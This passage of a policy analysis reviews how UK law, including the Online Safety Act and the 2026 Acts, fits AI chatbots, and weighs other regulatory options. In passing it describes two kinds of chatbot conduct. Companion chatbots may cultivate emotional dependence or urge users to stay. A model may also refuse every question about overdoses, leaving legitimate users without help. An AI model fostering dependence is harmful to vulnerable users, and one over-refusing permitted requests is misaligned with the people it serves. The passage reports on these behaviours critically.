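The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Under the new section, the Secretary of State "may by regulations amend any provision of this Act" to reduce the risk of harm from "illegal AI-generated content" and from "the use of AI services for the commission or facilitation of priority offences". The second category would include a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam messages.

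An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is. The definition does not mention other users or searching, so a companion app is clearly within the power. Regulations could do any of the following:

- impose the illegal content duties of user-to-user or search services on AI services, or similar duties written for them;
- cover every kind of illegal AI-generated content, even where the matching duty on a platform covers only the priority offences;
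- rewrite the Act's definitions so that an AI service counts as a user-to-user or search service;
- give Ofcom its usual powers to demand information, issue codes and fine companies;
- reach services based abroad, if they have links with the UK.

Ministers can also amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including the rule in section 192 about the state of mind of whoever controls a bot. That rule is the basis for the Foundation's question about illegal content. If ministers extend the duties but leave the rule unchanged, the Act could cover a companion app and still impose few duties about most of what it writes.

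Regulations under section 216A need approval from both Houses because they can amend an Act of Parliament. MPs and peers can debate a draft, but in practice they accept or reject it as a whole.

### Harmful but legal output

Section 216A does not cover content that is harmful but legal. The Online Safety Act's duties to protect children do, but section 216A gives ministers no clear way to impose those duties on a standalone chatbot. Stephenson Harwood identifies this as a serious remaining risk, particularly for children.

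The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which also became law at the end of April, gives ministers a different power. According to Stephenson Harwood, a new section 214A of the Online Safety Act lets the Secretary of State require specified internet services to prevent or restrict access by children under a specified age. The restriction can apply to a whole service or to particular features, and can take the form of a curfew or a screen-time limit. The power does not depend on whether content is illegal, so ministers could use it to keep children off a companion app altogether. But it does not appear to require a chatbot to be safer for those who can still use it, and it gives adults no protection.

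This power also needs regulations. Ministers had to publish a progress statement by late July 2026, and Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains that they must lay the first regulations before Parliament within 12 months of that statement. If they miss the deadline, they must explain why, and they get another six months. The first regulations could presumably deal with social media and leave chatbots for later.

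### The announcements of June and September 2026

Kendall published her plans on 15 June, after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. The main item was a ban on social media for under-16s. In a letter to Ofcom, the *June progress statement* (2026), she added one sentence on chatbots: "We will also ban AI chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s."

The ban could matter a lot for companion apps if it covered text, which the existing pornography duties exclude. Kendall's letter did not define "sexually explicit" or name the power she would use. Section 216A seems unsuitable because explicit writing is mostly legal, and that would leave the children's power or a new Act. Her wording also does not obviously cover romantic role-play, so a chatbot could apparently still act as a 13-year-old's jealous boyfriend as long as it never became explicit.

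In writing about age checks for the social media ban, Kendall said she intended to lay regulations by the end of the year. It is not clear that the chatbot ban is on the same timetable.

By September Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, was speaking for the government on online safety. Her statement of 8 September, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), was about nude images of children and did not mention chatbots. She promised primary legislation to make major technology companies build protections into phones and tablets, after talks with Apple and Google produced commitments she considered inadequate. She would reconsider the need for the law if the companies solved the problem first. She also said the government would require apps used by children to stop them seeing or sharing nudity, and would "explore what legislation is needed". That might eventually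 affect a companion app that generates nude pictures, but it would not address conversations about suicide.

### The legal position in December 2026

| Measure | Legal form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extending illegal content duties to AI services | Section 216A, a power to make regulations | Power in force since 29 April 2026 |
| Report to Parliament on progress towards those regulations | Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a duty on ministers | Due by 31 December 2026, unless ministers lay draft regulations first |
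| Restricting children's access to services or features | Section 214A, a power to make regulations | Enacted April 2026 |
| Ban on chatbots offering sexually explicit content to under-18s | Ministerial announcement | Announced 15 June 2026 |
| Nudity protections on devices | Promise of primary legislation | Announced 8 September 2026 |
| Nudity protections in apps used by children | Policy commitment, legal route undecided | Announced 8 September 2026 |

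Some press coverage made the April Act sound more complete than it was. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that chatbots such as Grok "are required" to protect users from illegal content. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) more accurately described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope".

A standalone chatbot with no search, sharing or pornographic output therefore seems to have gained no duties under the Online Safety Act since 2025. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing of 8 October (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. Ministers could in theory have changed that since, but they would have needed to finish consulting, lay a draft before Parliament and win a vote in each House within two months. Ofcom listed ChatGPT among the categorised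 services in July, but it did so because of ChatGPT's search engine and under the Act as it already stood.

Separately, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a criminal offence to make or supply "nudification" tools, as Stephenson Harwood notes. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes another offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. These offences can apply to standalone tools, but they prohibit particular products and do not require a general chatbot company to assess the risks its product poses to users. Much of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers choose, and the factsheet, published on 11 May, still described the optimised models as "not currently illegal".

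Ofcom has meanwhile kept studying services that it mostly cannot regulate. On 24 November 2026 it published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, and reported that eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults.

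## Why does a law written for platforms fit chatbots badly, and what are the alternatives?

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act's main duties for companies that carry or index other people's material. A social network does not write its users' posts and often learns what is in them only after they appear, so it has to look for harmful material, remove it and deal with complaints. Ministers and Ofcom described the Act as technology-neutral, which is fair for material that people post on social media.

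A chatbot's replies come from the provider's own model. The provider chose the training data, instructions and safeguards, and can change them before a user types anything. Although the Act makes no distinction between human and machine authors, it treats companies that produce content differently from those that host it.

This does not make chatbots harder to regulate in principle. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law, helped devise the "duty of care" model behind the Act. On 3 November 2026 she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that companies should bear some responsibility for the design of their services because they control that design. By that reasoning, a chatbot provider should have a stronger duty than a social network because the provider controls far more of what its users read. The Act leaves some providers out because Parliament attached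 most of the duty to content that passes between users. Woods said the Act "looks at a particular segment of the market".

### Ofcom's measures in a private conversation

In its open letter of November 2024, Ofcom recommended measures to regulated services, including a named person accountable for compliance, moderation that takes illegal content down quickly, enough trained moderators, highly effective age checks, and easy ways for users to report and complain. Suppose a 15-year-old uses an app with no sharing function to talk every night to a companion that the app's provider created.

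The role of accountable person is easy to apply to chatbot companies, but that person would be of little use without authority over how the company trains the model and when it releases a new version.

Age checks also work for chatbots, because a provider can check a user's age whether a person or a machine writes the content. Ofcom's investigation of the companion site Joi.com concerns such checks, and SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) put the service's UK audience at between 100,000 and 300,000 people a month. But an age check only controls who can use a service, so it doesn't help an adult in crisis or a 15-year-old on an app that accepts teenagers.

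Takedown has almost nothing to act on. By the time anyone identifies a dangerous reply, the only person who could see it has read it. Deleting it may stop her rereading it, but the model can write much the same thing the next night, or to somebody else. (Takedown does work on a character that a user has published, because many people may be talking to it.)

Moderators could read chatbot conversations, but they would see things that people thought they were telling nobody. A company can have moderators read only the conversations that software flags. Its staff would probably do more good by writing the model's rules, testing whether they can get the model to break them, and handling emergencies.

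Reporting works on a social network because any of the thousands of people who see a post can complain about it. In a private chat, only the person at risk sees the messages. A girl whose companion chatbot agrees that she should eat less may think it is the only one who understands her, and she is unlikely to report it. A report button still helps with faults that users recognise and dislike.

Chatbot developers would have to use training, output filters and testing to do most of what platforms do through takedown and moderation. In training, they can reward a model for refusing to describe methods of self-harm and for directing suicidal users to help, which makes bad replies rarer but doesn't rule them out. An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks some of them.

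In its response to Ofcom's plan of work, the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026), a British think tank, wrote that nobody had shown that automated tools and upload filters are effective at preventing harm. FIPR was not writing specifically about chatbots, but a chatbot filter can also miss a dangerous reply that avoids obvious words, or block a novelist's scene about suicide.

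FIPR also objects to restrictions on encryption, but that concern is weaker for chatbots than for private messaging. Scanning an encrypted message gives someone outside the conversation access to it, whereas a chatbot company normally has to process the user's words to reply. The remaining privacy questions are how long the company keeps conversations and who reads the flagged ones. A model that runs entirely on the user's device is an exception, since the provider may see nothing and the user may be able to remove any filter.

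Testing before release means having staff or outsiders pose as users and record how the model behaves. Testers need to ask more than one alarming question. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The institute held 180 test conversations with ten AI systems and examined 1,800 responses about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. It classed about one in thirty responses from mainstream systems as high-risk. Among those systems, companions did worse than general assistants, and harmful responses became more likely as conversations went on.

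The test conversations had at most ten prompts, while a person may talk to a companion chatbot for months. The study supports using longer tests, but it cannot show how a model behaves after a thousand messages. Providers would also need to repeat the tests whenever they changed the model.

Regulators can use the same method. In its *Transparency notice* (2026), Ofcom described plans to set up fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds and record what social media and video services show those accounts. It is also researching AI chatbot services. To study a chatbot, researchers would have to hold the conversations themselves, because there is no public feed to watch.

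### Harms that no single message contains

Before its 2026 consultation on children's online safety, the technology department told LBC it was concerned about the "emotionally dependent relationships" young people may form with chatbots. A companion chatbot might write that it missed the user, that it understands her better than her friends do, and that it wishes she would stay longer. None of these messages is illegal, and a moderator would probably pass each one. Any harm would come from hundreds of such messages over several months, while she sees less of other people.

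In November 2026 Ofcom published survey figures on how common this sort of use is, under the headline *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of those, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

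The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) gives more of the figures. Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and 82% weekly. Just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with one. In a separate sample of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot, 12% reported talking to AI characters and 8% using chatbots for mental health.

These figures measure use, not dependence. The 9% who wanted company come to about 7% of all online children surveyed, and many of them may be fine. But the figure could also understate emotional use, since Children of the Digital Age points out that a child who asks for advice may not think of it as companionship.

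The wording of the question seems to affect survey results a lot. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by the government's AI Security Institute. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 did so every day. The one-third figure is far higher than Ofcom's 8%, but the institute asked about a much broader kind of use and included voice assistants such as Alexa.

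Emotional use is not always bad, either. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in the UK, cites early research suggesting that companions may relieve loneliness for people who lack other support, and studies that warn of dependency. A rule that only made chatbots colder could therefore hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

The Online Safety Act takes some account of patterns. It counts harm from how content is disseminated as well as from the content's nature, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted in its July 2025 report. That could help with a campaign of abusive messages on a platform, but it is a poor fit for a companion chatbot whose messages are all pleasant and go to one person.

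### Extending the illegal content duties

The government favours using its new power to extend the illegal content duties to standalone chatbots. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their models produce illegal material or help people commit serious offences. This would probably work best for illegal images, because a provider can test whether its model will make them and block those it recognises.

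Free-expression groups have long objected to duties of this kind. While the bill was before Parliament, Article 19 warned that platforms would remove lawful speech to protect themselves. A chatbot's refusal is less obviously censorship, since it does not stop the user from writing or publishing anything. But people also use chatbots to find information. If a model refuses every question about overdoses, it fails the worried parent as well as the person at risk, and there is no deleted post to appeal about.

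The bigger problem is that the duties would not cover dependence on chatbots or replies that are harmful but legal. They could also miss other harmful replies, because criminal intent is often hard to establish from a written reply.

It is also unclear how well the duties work on platforms. At the November hearing, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the responsible secretary of state when the government published its first plans for the law, replied that harms were multiplying, so a lack of change was not necessarily a failure. He thought the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Woods said that enforcement was only beginning.

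Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, complained that Ofcom had told peers that platforms had no obligation to look for illegal content proactively, although the Act requires them to prevent access to it. This matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because a social network that waits for complaints will at least receive some, while a chatbot company may never hear from the person at risk in a private chat. A duty only to react would therefore achieve very little for chatbots.

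Ministers would therefore be wise to write prevention into the regulations explicitly. Woods observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown and age verification. If the regulations only copied the platform duties, Ofcom might well produce another code about takedown.

### Separate duties for AI providers

In paragraph 76 of its report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed duties designed for generative AI platforms. Providers would have to:

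- give Ofcom risk assessments covering different prompts and outputs, including how far the service can create or spread illegal, harmful or misleading content;
- explain how the model responds to sensitive topics and what guardrails it has;
- give users ways to send feedback, complain and flag outputs;
- prevent children from accessing inappropriate or harmful outputs.

This proposal would cover much more than the government's plan. A provider would have to assess a reply that encourages an adult to starve herself, even if nobody committed an offence. The duty to explain guardrails also concerns decisions the provider makes, whereas takedown concerns a single reply after the chatbot has produced it. But the proposal is still mainly about outputs, and Parliament would need to add users' dependence on chatbots for providers to have to assess it.

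The proposal's weak point is the word "misleading". A chatbot asked about immigration has to answer or refuse, and a company that must report to Ofcom on misleading answers has a reason to favour answers it thinks Ofcom will like. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's own principle that neither government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth". In the proposal's defence, requiring a company to assess and explain a risk is different from requiring it to give approved answers. Parliament could also drop "misleading" and keep the rest of the proposal.

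Speaking about reform in general, Woods said in November that bringing in something entirely new would take time and discourage companies from complying with the current rules. This is a strong argument against replacing the Act, but a weaker one against adding duties for companies that have none. The Act already has a separate set of duties for pornography publishers.

Wright warned against a list of dos and don'ts, which in this field goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. The MPs broadly agreed and wanted rules based on principles that would survive changes in technology. Most of paragraph 76 meets that standard, because a risk assessment can be updated as the product changes.

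### Product-safety rules

Another option is to regulate chatbots as products, since a chatbot provider is more like a manufacturer than a social network. The provider would have to identify foreseeable dangers, test for them before release, report serious incidents afterwards, and withdraw or repair any version that proved unsafe. The tests could cover dependence by checking whether a companion chatbot pressures people to stay when they try to leave.

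The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a demanding version of supplier responsibility in *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines and medical devices. The peers who voted in March 2026 to criminalise the supply of certain chatbots also treated the supplier as responsible for what its product does, but relied on punishment rather than approval.

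Existing product law does not cover a chatbot app. The *Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025* gives ministers broad powers to set safety requirements, but it defines a product as a "tangible item" that results from a method of production. A talking teddy bear is tangible, so ministers could presumably regulate the chatbot inside it. The same chatbot on a phone would fall outside the Act unless Parliament changed the definition.

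Industry's best objection is that no test can show a general-purpose model is safe, because people can ask it anything. The same dispute arose in California in 2025 over AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Its opponents included TechNet, a trade group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

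That is a good argument against requiring a chatbot to be incapable of harm, but ordinary product law does not require that even of kettles or cars. A workable rule would require a provider to run specified tests, meet a set standard and fix any problems the tests found. This would still burden small companies. Many of them build companion chatbots on a larger developer's model, so the law would have to divide the testing between the two companies.

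Free-expression groups could fairly add that a chatbot's output is more like a book than a household appliance, and that a regulator that approves chatbots before release is close to licensing speech. Pre-release tests are easy to defend if they check whether a model gives a suicidal user instructions for suicide, but not if they check its opinions on immigration.

### Age limits on particular functions

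The last option is to let children use chatbots but switch off some features. The government supports this approach, and in June 2026 it promised to ban sexually explicit chatbot content for under-18s. A provider could keep homework help open to everyone but require an age check for sexual role-play. It might also limit how late at night a child can use a companion chatbot.

*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) argues that the under-18s ban on "romantic companion" chatbots, which it describes as part of the June announcement, aims at the wrong danger, because teenagers overwhelmingly turn to ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner. Ofcom's survey gives this some support, since its figure for using chatbots for company covers chatbots generally and not just companion apps. A provider can disable erotic role-play fairly cleanly but cannot disable confiding, because confiding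 is just conversation about a different subject.

The government could reply that sexual role-play with children is worth stopping even if it is not the main problem. That seems right, but it also means the ban is not enough on its own.

Privacy groups object to the age checks. A service cannot identify children without checking adults too, and Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, has warned about the sensitive data people give to age-check companies. FIPR has raised similar concerns about restricting anonymity for adults and children. Anonymity may matter especially to someone who wants to ask a chatbot about abuse at home or their sexuality. Limiting particular functions would protect privacy better than banning children from whole services, because adults would have to prove their age only to use a restricted function.

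*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) calls for a move from "locks and blocks" to "relational accountability". California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed AB 1064, is a modest step in that direction. At least every three hours, operators of companion chatbots must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Reminders are easy to ignore and may do little for a teenager already attached to a companion. But the duty depends on how long the conversation lasts, so nobody has to find an illegal or harmful message before it applies.
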